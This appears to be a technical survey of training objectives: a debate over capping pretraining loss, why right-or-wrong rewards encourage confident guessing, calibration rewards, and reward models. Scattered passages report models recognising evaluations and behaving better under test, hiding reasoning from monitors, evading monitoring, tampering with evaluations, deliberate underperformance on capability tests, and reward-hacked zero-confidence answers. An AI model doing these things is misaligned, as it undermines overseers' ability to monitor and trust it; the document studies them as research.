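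The way a company splits text into tokens affects its model's log-perplexity, which is an average per token. Suppose two companies test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of code. The first company's tokenizer, the program that splits the text, produces 250 tokens, and its model's average loss is 0.80 nats per token. The second company's tokenizer produces 400 shorter tokens, and its model's average loss is 0.50. Both models have a total loss of 200 nats, so they predict the text equally well. But if the limit were 0.70 nats per token, the second company would already have crossed it, while the first could continue developing its model.

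Dividing by the length of the text in bytes removes this difference:

$$\text{bits per byte}=\frac{\text{number of tokens}\times\text{loss per token in nats}}{\text{number of bytes}\times\ln 2}.$$

Both models score 0.289 bits per byte, a measure Suleyman suggested using in future comparisons. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that tokenizer differences are a practical problem for Anthropic, whose tokenizer produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A limit per token would make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than they are. Three OpenAI employees replied that adjusting for this is not hard and that the company had not made a specific proposal.

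The same issue could affect OpenAI's own curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a vocabulary about twice as large, so it usually splits text into fewer, longer tokens. If it produced 3% fewer tokens on this code, GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 would equal 0.877 in the older units. The improvement since GPT-4 would then be about 0.03 instead of less than 0.01, and part of the flat stretch in the curve would disappear.

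Bits per byte can't be used to compare models tested on different texts, because repetitive code is easier to predict than a novel. Anthropic and OpenAI each used their own data, so Kaplan compares only the shapes of their curves. A shared test set would solve this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could make one fairly easily (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026). Even on a shared test set, models trained on different data could have equal loss but different abilities, as the experiments by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showed. Microsoft's 0.819 shows that its base model predicts OpenAI's code about as well as OpenAI's comparable model does, but not that the two models are equally intelligent.

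### Equal loss, different abilities

Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. Kaplan objects to using it as a limit because large-scale reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable while its pretraining loss stays the same.

To measure the abilities of finished models, Kaplan uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The research organisation Epoch AI developed the original, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The page *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains that it uses item response theory, a statistical method for placing test-takers and tests on one scale. In the standard form of this method, the expected result of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ is

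$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_b(C_m-D_b)}},$$

where $C_m$ is the model's ability, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty should get half the marks. Two models that took different tests can still be compared if other models link the tests together. The scale is arbitrary. As Globaia explains, Epoch fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores have meaning.

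Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures from Kaplan's reply:

| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's test | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, but their scores differ by up to 22 points. Since April 2024 the best score on the public index has risen by about 15 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, so 22 points is roughly a year and a half of progress at the frontier. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have nearly equal losses, but their scores are 130, 133 and 140.

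GPT-4.5 is a more direct problem for the proposal, because a limit of 0.89 would have blocked it but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. A safety limit needs an upper bound, because it is meant to ensure that permitted models are not too capable.

The table also contains some support for Pachocki. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 had the extensive reinforcement learning that turned o1 and o3 into reasoning models, and GPT-4.5, which had the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. GPT-4.5 came out nine months later, so better post-training may explain part of the gap, but the result is what one would expect if a better base model raises ability when the later training is similar.

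Anthropic's version of the index relies mostly on internal benchmarks, which outsiders can't check, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones, according to the page *Epoch AI*. But the main point doesn't depend on Anthropic's version. On the public index, Epoch AI puts GPT-4 at 126, 24 points below GPT-5. Yet Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's curve as showing little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart.

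In 2026 loss and capability diverged in another way, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but two capability indexes showed no such break in their trends. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR presents this as a hypothesis in a research note that had less review than its usual reports. Whatever the cause, both measures were needed to detect the change in pretraining as well as the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, most of which did not show up in loss.

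### Raising the loss on purpose

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could manipulate the measure. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to become less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. Developers normally try to lower the loss, which is hard. To stay within a limit, they would only need to raise it, and they could do so without making the model less useful.

Larsen and colleagues at the forecasting group AI Futures Project give the example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. A developer could also raise the loss less obviously. If a symbol makes up 1 in 1,000 tokens of the test text, dividing its probability by $e^{100}$ raises the average loss by 0.10, enough to move a model from 0.65 to 0.75, while the model's predictions elsewhere barely change.

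An auditor who looked at the loss on each token would notice this at once. Other changes are harder to judge because a company might have good technical reasons for them. Larsen and colleagues consider a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at a time, adopts an unusual tokenizer, or adds data that worsens the model's perplexity in a way that further training can't easily undo. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to reveal abilities that its developer has hidden.

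Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, thinks it is surely easy to raise perplexity with only a trivial loss of useful ability. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known dataset would be easy, but thinks a base model's perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures. Developers could also game capability tests, an alternative measure, by training a model to do badly on them.

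### More reinforcement learning

If a limit applied only to pretraining, companies could keep improving their products by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan expects them to combine smaller base models with more post-training, and thinks this could be less safe because flawed rewards can teach models to raise their scores in unwanted ways.

Kaplan cites automated misalignment scores for four Claude models as evidence that larger base models need not be less safe. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the scores, in order of increasing model size, as 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2, where lower is better. This is weak evidence for the objection because it covers only four models, which may differ in more than size. Kaplan also warns that models are getting better at recognising evaluations, which complicates the trend because a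 model may behave better than usual when it recognises a test. The scores also don't compare a small model that had heavy reinforcement learning with a large one that had little.

Another argument for restricting pretraining concerns safety, and Kaplan accepts part of it. A stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down where a monitor could read it. Claude Mythos 5.1 is better than earlier models at controlling what appears in its written reasoning when asked to. A weaker base model that depends on long written reasoning might be easier to supervise, even if its test scores were just as high. Kaplan proposes strengthening the monitoring models as the monitored models grow, which could help catch specific misconduct such as escaping from a restricted computer or tampering with an evaluation.

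Kaplan wants developers to use several measures instead of a single limit on loss. They would track a capability index for finished models, test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and measure how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors working inside the companies would check the results. Developers would also wait before using a new frontier model internally to help build its successor. These measures are closer to the dangers that both companies describe, but most are available only once a model is finished. Engineers can measure loss during pretraining and stop training before they spend anything on reinforcement learning.

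### Two claims about loss

Pachocki claims that loss tracks both the quality of base models and how dangerous the finished systems could become. The evidence for the first claim is much stronger. Controlled experiments support it when the training data stays the same, and OpenAI has relied on loss through several generations of models.

The published curve adds less support than it seems to, because it only checks the ranking of 13 models from one company, and almost everything about those models improved over time, including their post-training. Mowshowitz accepts that loss and mathematical ability improved together but doubts that this shows one caused the other. Pachocki also matched abilities to loss values after seeing the models. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values, and Pachocki agrees that they were not clear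 in advance. The forecast for 0.68 to 0.70 doesn't specify an ability, so it would be hard to prove wrong. Microsoft's model allows a better test. If loss largely determines what a base model can become, MAI-2 Base should perform about as well as GPT-5.6 Sol after equivalent post-training.

On the second claim, Kaplan's figures are enough to show that a loss limit can't work alone. Larsen and colleagues think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could probably build smarter systems despite the limit. They also worry about discoveries that companies make but don't use during a limit. If the limit ended, or if someone stole the discoveries, a company could very quickly reach the point where it would have been without the limit. They would therefore restrict research on pretraining algorithms as well.

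Even so, Larsen and colleagues support the proposal, though they prefer other ways of slowing development. They think that omitting post-training makes it incomplete but not harmful, and that a first agreed standard could be amended. This seems right if a limit on loss is only one of several conditions, and Pachocki's wording allows for that by mentioning "other measurements". The larger risk is that regulators would treat a model above the limit as safe because of its loss, even though o3 had a higher loss than GPT-4.5.

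The safety benefit of a loss limit depends on how much reinforcement learning can improve a weaker base model. The published figures can't be used to determine this because base models and post-training changed together. A company could find out by applying the same reinforcement learning to several base models with different losses, then testing their abilities and how well they evade monitors. If the weaker models matched the stronger ones on both, limiting pretraining would achieve little. If they matched them on ability but remained easier to monitor, Pachocki would have a good argument for the limit, even though Kaplan is right about the scores.

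## Right-or-wrong rewards: models that guess and sound certain

Developers usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning on questions with known answers. A program compares the model's final answer with the stored one and gives one point for a match and zero otherwise. Most benchmarks grade finished models the same way. People who rely on the answers want the model to be correct and to admit when it doesn't know, but the reward measures only whether the answer is correct.

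A minimiser check shows that this reward favours guessing over admitting uncertainty. If the model's best guess has a chance $p$ of being right, guessing earns $p$ on average and "I don't know" earns 0, so guessing is better whenever $p$ is above zero. Even picking a random date for a stranger's birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point. The reward is also the same however certain the answer sounds, so training doesn't discourage a confident tone.

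### False statements from clean data

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the first author, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The researchers argue that next-token training would cause such errors even if every sentence in the training data were true, and that right-or-wrong grading later in training helps to keep them.

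For the first stage, they compare writing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Let $V$ be the set of valid statements, including "I don't know", and $E$ the set of plausible false ones. The test for recognition is half valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half false statements, drawn at random from $E$. Any language model can take this test if we count a statement as accepted when the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$. If $\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}$ is the share of test statements the model misjudges, the probability that it writes a false statement is at least

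$$\mathrm{err}\;\ge\;2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{iiv}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta .$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and their actual share of the training text. The proof counts the two kinds of mistake separately:

1. Suppose the model accepts a share $a$ of the false statements. Each has a probability above $1/|E|$, so together the model writes them with a probability of at least $a$.
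2. Suppose it rejects a share $r$ of the valid text. It must then give the statements it rejects a total probability of at least $r-\delta$. The valid ones can account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this, since each has a probability of $1/|E|$ or less. The rest goes to false statements.
3. Adding the two amounts gives at least $a+r-|V|/|E|-\delta$, and $a+r$ is twice the share of misjudged test statements.

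If a person's birthday does not appear in the training data, and we ignore "I don't know" for now, there is one valid date and 364 false ones, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date and gets half the test wrong. The bound is then $1-1/364$, or 99.7%, which is almost exactly how often a random date is wrong.

Training on cross-entropy keeps $\delta$ small. If the model gave too much total probability to the statements it accepts, scaling those probabilities down would lower the loss. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never make a false statement, but it would have a large $\delta$ and predict ordinary text very badly. The bound therefore applies to base models and does not rule out removing the errors in post-training.

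The theory gives a rough error rate for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. Suppose the training data contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, 200 of them for people whose birthday appears only once. By an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing, the next mention has about a 20% chance of being of someone new. The model can't infer that person's birthday, so if it gives dates as often as the training text does, it will be wrong on about 20% of birthday questions. Kalai and colleagues' theorem subtracts $\delta$ and two corrections from this 20%, and one of the corrections shrinks as the number of training examples grows. Before subtracting $\delta$, the result is about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

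Other errors come from weak models and disappear in better ones. DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the letters and found one.

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, claim that every language model will inevitably make false statements. One of their proofs uses the halting problem, which asks whether a program will ever stop and which no algorithm can solve in all cases. But the proof assumes the model always answers yes or no. A model that may say "I don't know" can avoid false statements by leaving some questions unanswered. These proofs limit which questions a model can answer correctly, but they don't show that it has to guess at the rest.

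### Why grading keeps the guesses

Post-training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but this usually lowers its benchmark scores. Of the ten popular benchmarks Kalai and colleagues looked at, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give "I don't know" partial credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains false statements.

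OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined the other 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly. o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, even though it made almost three times as many errors.

The repair that Kalai and colleagues propose is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer, where $t$ is a confidence threshold stated in the question. "I don't know" still earns 0. An answer with a chance $p$ of being right then earns, on average,

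$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}=\frac{p-t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p$ exceeds $t$. Here is what the two models' SimpleQA answers would earn per 100 questions:

| Threshold $t$ | Penalty for an error | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | **24** |
| 0.5 | 1 | **−4** | −51 |
| 0.75 | 3 | **−56** | −201 |
| 0.9 | 9 | **−212** | −651 |

(The 2025 paper gives the penalty at a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The older model scores higher only if the penalty for an error is less than about 0.04 points. A model that declined every question would outscore both at any threshold of 0.5 or higher. However, neither model was told about the penalties, and a model that was told could have declined more often.

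Exams have used such penalties for decades, and so have some tests of false statements. Kalai and colleagues also suggest stating the penalty in the question, so that a single model can guess when errors carry no penalty and hold back when the penalty is high. They recommend making these changes in the main benchmarks, because developers can ignore a separate honesty test if it conflicts with the scores that everyone compares.

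*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, illustrates the conflict. The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each SimpleQA question twice, and withheld the answer if the model judged its two attempts inconsistent. This reduced both errors and accuracy in all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. They report that the method is worth adopting when the evaluation states the penalty for errors and scores answers accordingly.

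This is good evidence that accuracy scores penalise caution, but weaker evidence that they cause false statements to persist. Nobody has compared developers who face different scoring systems. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it declined to answer half the questions and scored slightly lower than its predecessor, so the pressure from benchmarks can't be decisive.

Another objection is that not every wrong answer is a guess. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that models can repeat common human misconceptions and give confident answers that are false. A penalty won't stop a model from giving an answer that it wrongly rates as 95% likely to be correct. The same paper points out that a grader looking for an exact match can reject a valid answer worded differently, and the model would then be penalized for it. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their three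 categories are also crude, since a slightly wrong date and a dangerously wrong dose would lose the same number of points.

### Training with a stated threshold

A penalty in a benchmark helps only if models can learn to respond to it. Wu and colleagues trained a model with randomly chosen thresholds stated in the prompt, but it made about as many errors whatever the threshold was. He, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that the training algorithm had been removing most of the information about the penalty.

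The algorithm, called GRPO, has the model answer each question several times. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. The result determines how strongly training encourages or discourages that answer. Suppose half the answers in a group are wrong and the other half are "I don't know". With a threshold of 0.5 the rewards are −1 and 0, and with a threshold of 0.9 they are −9 and 0. After both steps, each pair becomes −1 and +1. The size of the penalty cancels out in this way in any group with only two different rewards, and when all the rewards are equal the model learns nothing from the group. The size of the penalty therefore affects training only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and "I don't know", and these were rare.

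He and colleagues removed the division. The penalty then grew without limit as $t$ approached 1, so questions with high thresholds began to dominate training. To correct this, they multiplied all the rewards by $(1-t)^b$ and gradually raised $b$ from 0 to 1. Multiplying every reward for a question by the same positive number doesn't change whether answering raises the expected reward.

They trained a four-billion-parameter model on 30,000 mathematics and reading questions and tested it on eight benchmarks. As the stated threshold rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and the accuracy of the answers it gave rose from about 68% to 81%. When they put the division back, the model again behaved much the same at every threshold. This shows that one model can learn to adjust to the stated threshold, although its accuracy at 0.9 was about 81%,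 short of the 90% requested.

The method did much worse on obscure facts, where Kalai and colleagues' theory best predicts errors. On a version of SimpleQA, a 30-billion-parameter model trained with the method fell short of the requested accuracy by an average of 37 percentage points, the same as a model trained on the ordinary reward. It lost fewer points because it declined more often, but declining every question would have avoided any loss.

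### Adding a reward for honest confidence

The model can instead state how confident it is and leave the threshold to the user. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $c=1$ for a correct answer and $c=0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2 .$$

The second term is the Brier score, a proper scoring rule, with its sign reversed. A correct answer earns $1-(1-q)^2=2q-q^2$, and a wrong one loses $q^2$. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

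$$p(2q-q^2)-(1-p)q^2=2pq-q^2=p^2-(q-p)^2 .$$

This is highest when the model honestly states $q=p$, which earns $p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence is perfectly calibrated, but it earns 0, less than any honest attempt with some chance of success.

This reward is closely related to the penalties in the previous subsection, because the Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Suppose a user accepts an answer whenever $q$ is at least $t$, gains $1-t$ if it is right and loses $t$ if it is wrong. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the user's gain is

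$$\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt=cq-\tfrac12q^2 .$$

He and colleagues point out that twice this amount is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward.

### Why the log score fails

The log score is also proper, so it might seem to work just as well. Replacing the Brier term with it gives a reward of $1+\ln q$ for a correct answer and $\ln(1-q)$ for a wrong one. Honest confidence is still the best choice for any given answer, and it earns on average

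$$p+p\ln p+(1-p)\ln(1-p)=p-H(p),$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$.

| Chance of being right, $p$ | 0 | 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward with Brier term | 0 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Expected reward with log term | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.00 | 0.57 |

Below about $p=0.65$, an honest attempt has a negative expected reward with the log term, so the model does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence. Increasing the reward for a correct answer reduces the problem but can't remove it, because the log penalty has no upper limit. If a correct answer earned 5 points, the model would still do better by deliberately failing when its best answer had less than about a 1.8% chance of being correct.

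A bounded penalty can also fail if its weight is too large. If the Brier term is doubled, a model that states its true probability $p$ of being correct has an expected reward of $p-2p(1-p)=p(2p-1)$, which is negative when $p$ is between zero and one half. Damani and colleagues weight the two terms equally, which is the most weight the Brier term can have without giving some less likely answers a higher expected reward than more likely ones.

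Damani and colleagues tested the log version on a toy task, predicting the next of five symbols after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model could also give an invalid answer, and it soon did so almost every time with zero confidence, which gave it perfect calibration and 0% accuracy. The Brier version kept making real predictions and got 34.4% right. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph, the log version didn't collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, compared with 62.1% for the Brier version. They think the outcome depends on the data and the size of the model. The minimiser check found a real weakness, but training doesn't always reach the output with the highest reward.

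### Accuracy and calibration after training

For the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model with seven billion parameters, on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions, and both from another third, so that the model would have good reason to doubt some of its answers. The model wrote its reasoning and an answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence in the answer. For comparison, they trained the same base model on the right-or-wrong reward, and trained a second model of the same size to estimate whether the resulting model's answers were right.

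The table shows results on HotpotQA and six other datasets covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bands of answers, grouped by confidence.

| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Brier score | Accuracy elsewhere | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
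| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | **63.0%** | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Right-or-wrong reward plus second model | **63.0%** | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Brier reward | 62.1% | **0.03** | **0.21** | **56.2%** | **0.21** | **0.21** |

Damani and colleagues conclude that ordinary reinforcement learning harms calibration. Their figures support this only on unfamiliar questions, where calibration error rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA it fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model became more accurate while its stated confidence stayed very high. Almost all of its confidences were above 90%, and they were no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. The comparison is also slightly unfair to this model, because it was not trained to state a confidence.

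There is other evidence that reinforcement learning can damage calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 graphs showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Work by Bereket and Leskovec, cited by He and colleagues, shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation itself contributes to overconfidence. Damani and colleagues had removed that division from their training.

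The calibration error of 0.03 doesn't by itself show that the model can tell its better answers from its worse ones. Since 62% of its answers were correct, always saying "62%" would give a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.24. Training with the Brier reward brought the score down to 0.21, so the model had learned to tell them apart, but only moderately well. It gave a randomly chosen correct answer higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 69% of the time. On one common-sense test, the model trained on the right-or-wrong reward also seemed well calibrated, but only because its accuracy happened to be about 90%.

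A second experiment used 15,000 mathematics problems for training. The Brier reward reduced the calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost no change in accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The second model matched that calibration error and had a slightly better Brier score, but using it doubles the number of large models to train and run.

Most of the benefit came from the reward. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its doubts lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained on the Brier reward had an error of 0.09 even when told to skip the analysis. But when the Brier term was the only reward and training on it covered the whole response, the model gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0%.

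### Follow-up work in 2026

He and colleagues compared the two repairs by turning the stated confidences into decisions to answer or decline. They gave 1 − $t$ points for a correct answer and took away $t$ for a wrong one. With four billion parameters, the Brier reward scored higher than the stated threshold, at 0.235 points per question against 0.214. With 30 billion, it scored lower, at 0.236 against 0.261. They also noticed that the Brier-trained model stated confidences only in steps of 0.1, so thresholds of 0.82 and 0.88 would lead to the same decisions.

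*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points to a likely reason. Reinforcement learning can't reward a confidence that the model never outputs, just as it couldn't reward the film quote that one model never produced. If a model almost never outputs 0.35, training will rarely reinforce that value, even when it would have earned more reward.

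*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) trains the confidence separately so that it can't distort the choice of answer. It proves that the model's average confidence on each question should then match how often its answers to that question are right. This is weaker than accurate confidence in each answer, because a model could meet it while being equally confident in its right and wrong answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) keeps the Brier reward and also uses the confidence the model expresses during its reasoning.

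Some newer rewards don't guarantee that a model will report its confidence honestly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two that are not proper. One uses the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy, and the other uses how well confidence separates true answers from false ones. The second could be enough for someone who only wants to rank answers by reliability. A user who needs "90%" to mean nine times out of ten still needs a proper rule. They also need a grader that recognises correct answers, because the model learns how likely the grader is to accept an answer.

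## Human preferences: reward models and direct preference optimisation

A program can check a date or a sum against a stored answer, but a request for a letter of condolence has no single correct answer to check against. For requests like this, developers show people two answers and ask which is better, then turn the choices into a loss. The intended property is that people prefer the model's answers.

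### From choices to a loss

The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that people prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A reward model is a neural network that computes this score. Engineers train it on pairs in which people preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, using the loss

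$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If two answers score 2 and 1, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer the first. The loss is 0.31 if a rater prefers the first and 1.31 if the rater prefers the second.

This is log loss applied to people's choices, so it passes a minimiser check as a forecast of those choices. If 70% of people prefer the first answer, the expected loss is lowest when that answer's score exceeds the second's by $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. Only the gap between scores affects the loss, so adding 5 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. The assumption that one number per answer can capture people's preferences is weaker. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, note that if people prefer A to B 60% of the time and B to C 70% of the time, the Bradley–Terry model requires them to prefer A to C 78% of the time. Real raters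 may not be so consistent.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

Here $\pi$ is the model being trained, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the reference model, is a fixed copy made before this training began. The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for moving.

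### Accuracy and reward variance

Researchers usually rank reward models by accuracy, the share of answer pairs that they put in the same order as people do. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, show that training also depends on how far apart the scores are, which accuracy does not measure. Suppose a language model writes a good answer and a bad one equally often. One reward model scores them 1 and −1, and another scores them 0.01 and −0.01. Both are perfectly accurate, but training pushes the language model toward an answer in proportion to how far its score is above the average, so the push is 100 times weaker with the second reward model.

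Reward variance is the variance of the scores a reward model gives to the language model's own answers. In the example it is 1 for the first reward model and 0.0001 for the second. Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. Researchers already knew that the slope is small when the variance is low. Razin and colleagues also proved that the slope can't steepen quickly, because the higher derivatives are small too.

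They also proved that a very inaccurate reward model can work well. Suppose it scores one excellent answer far above the rest and orders all the others wrongly. With 1,000 possible answers, its accuracy is only 0.2%, because only the pairs that include the excellent answer are in the right order. Training still quickly raises the probability of that answer. The theorem covers a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every answer, and it shows only that such reward models exist.

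Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, in place of human raters. They trained five reward models on its choices, varying how many of the answer pairs came from Pythia-2.8B, the language model they planned to train. The other pairs came from a public dataset. For a sixth reward model, they divided ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half the prompts, which doesn't change the ranking of answers to any prompt. They put all the reward models on the same overall scale.

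| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on public answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% from Pythia | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% from Pythia | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% from Pythia | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| No pairs from Pythia | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
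| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunken reward model raised ArmoRM's score significantly more slowly than less accurate ones did. In the first couple of epochs, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised ArmoRM's score more than training on ArmoRM itself. Across the six substitutes for ArmoRM, the first epoch's gain in ArmoRM's score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers.

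The negative figure depends heavily on the shrunken reward model, which is artificial because half of its prompts give the language model almost nothing to learn from. The 0.83 was also the highest of several results. The correlation was between 0.26 and 0.41 in three other versions of the experiment, which used a smaller Pythia and in two cases also changed its earlier training or the stand-in for human raters. Variance predicted the rise in the reward used for training much better, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98. This makes sense because variance affects how fast training moves, while accuracy affects whether it moves in a useful direction.

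Zhang and Ranganath provide independent evidence that a perfect reward can give worse results than a learned one. They trained Pythia-2.8B on two collections of conversations and measured its win rate, or how often a judge preferred its answers to the original model's. When they replaced the learned reward model with the judge itself, the win rate fell in all eight comparisons, in one case from 69% to 50%. They attribute the drop to difficulties in optimisation. Low variance could be one of these, but the judge's reward was also noisy because it depended on comparing each answer with a single random answer from the original model.

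### The right reward model depends on the language model

The same reward model can suit one language model and not another, because reward variance depends on which answers the language model writes. A reward model that favours a single answer gives no useful signal to a language model that never writes that answer. Similarly, one model could not learn the film quote from rewards because it never produced it.

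Razin and colleagues tested this with four public reward models and six language models. The table shows the gain in ArmoRM's score, averaged over three runs. The number in brackets after each reward model's name is its accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark.

| Language model | GRM-Llama (90.9) | GRM-Gemma (88.4) | Tulu (74.5) | RM-Gemma (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | **0.176** | 0.173 | 0.108 |
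| Pythia-2.8B | **0.167** | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | **0.320** | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | **0.272** | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | **0.124** | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | **0.099** | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The benchmark's top reward model came first for four of the six language models, so the benchmark was a better guide than one might expect from the paper's argument. However, the lead in the last row is smaller than the variation between runs. RM-Gemma had the highest reward variance for every language model and always produced the largest rise in its own score, but this rarely carried over to ArmoRM's score. Variance alone was no better a guide than the benchmark. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the lowest variance gave the best result.

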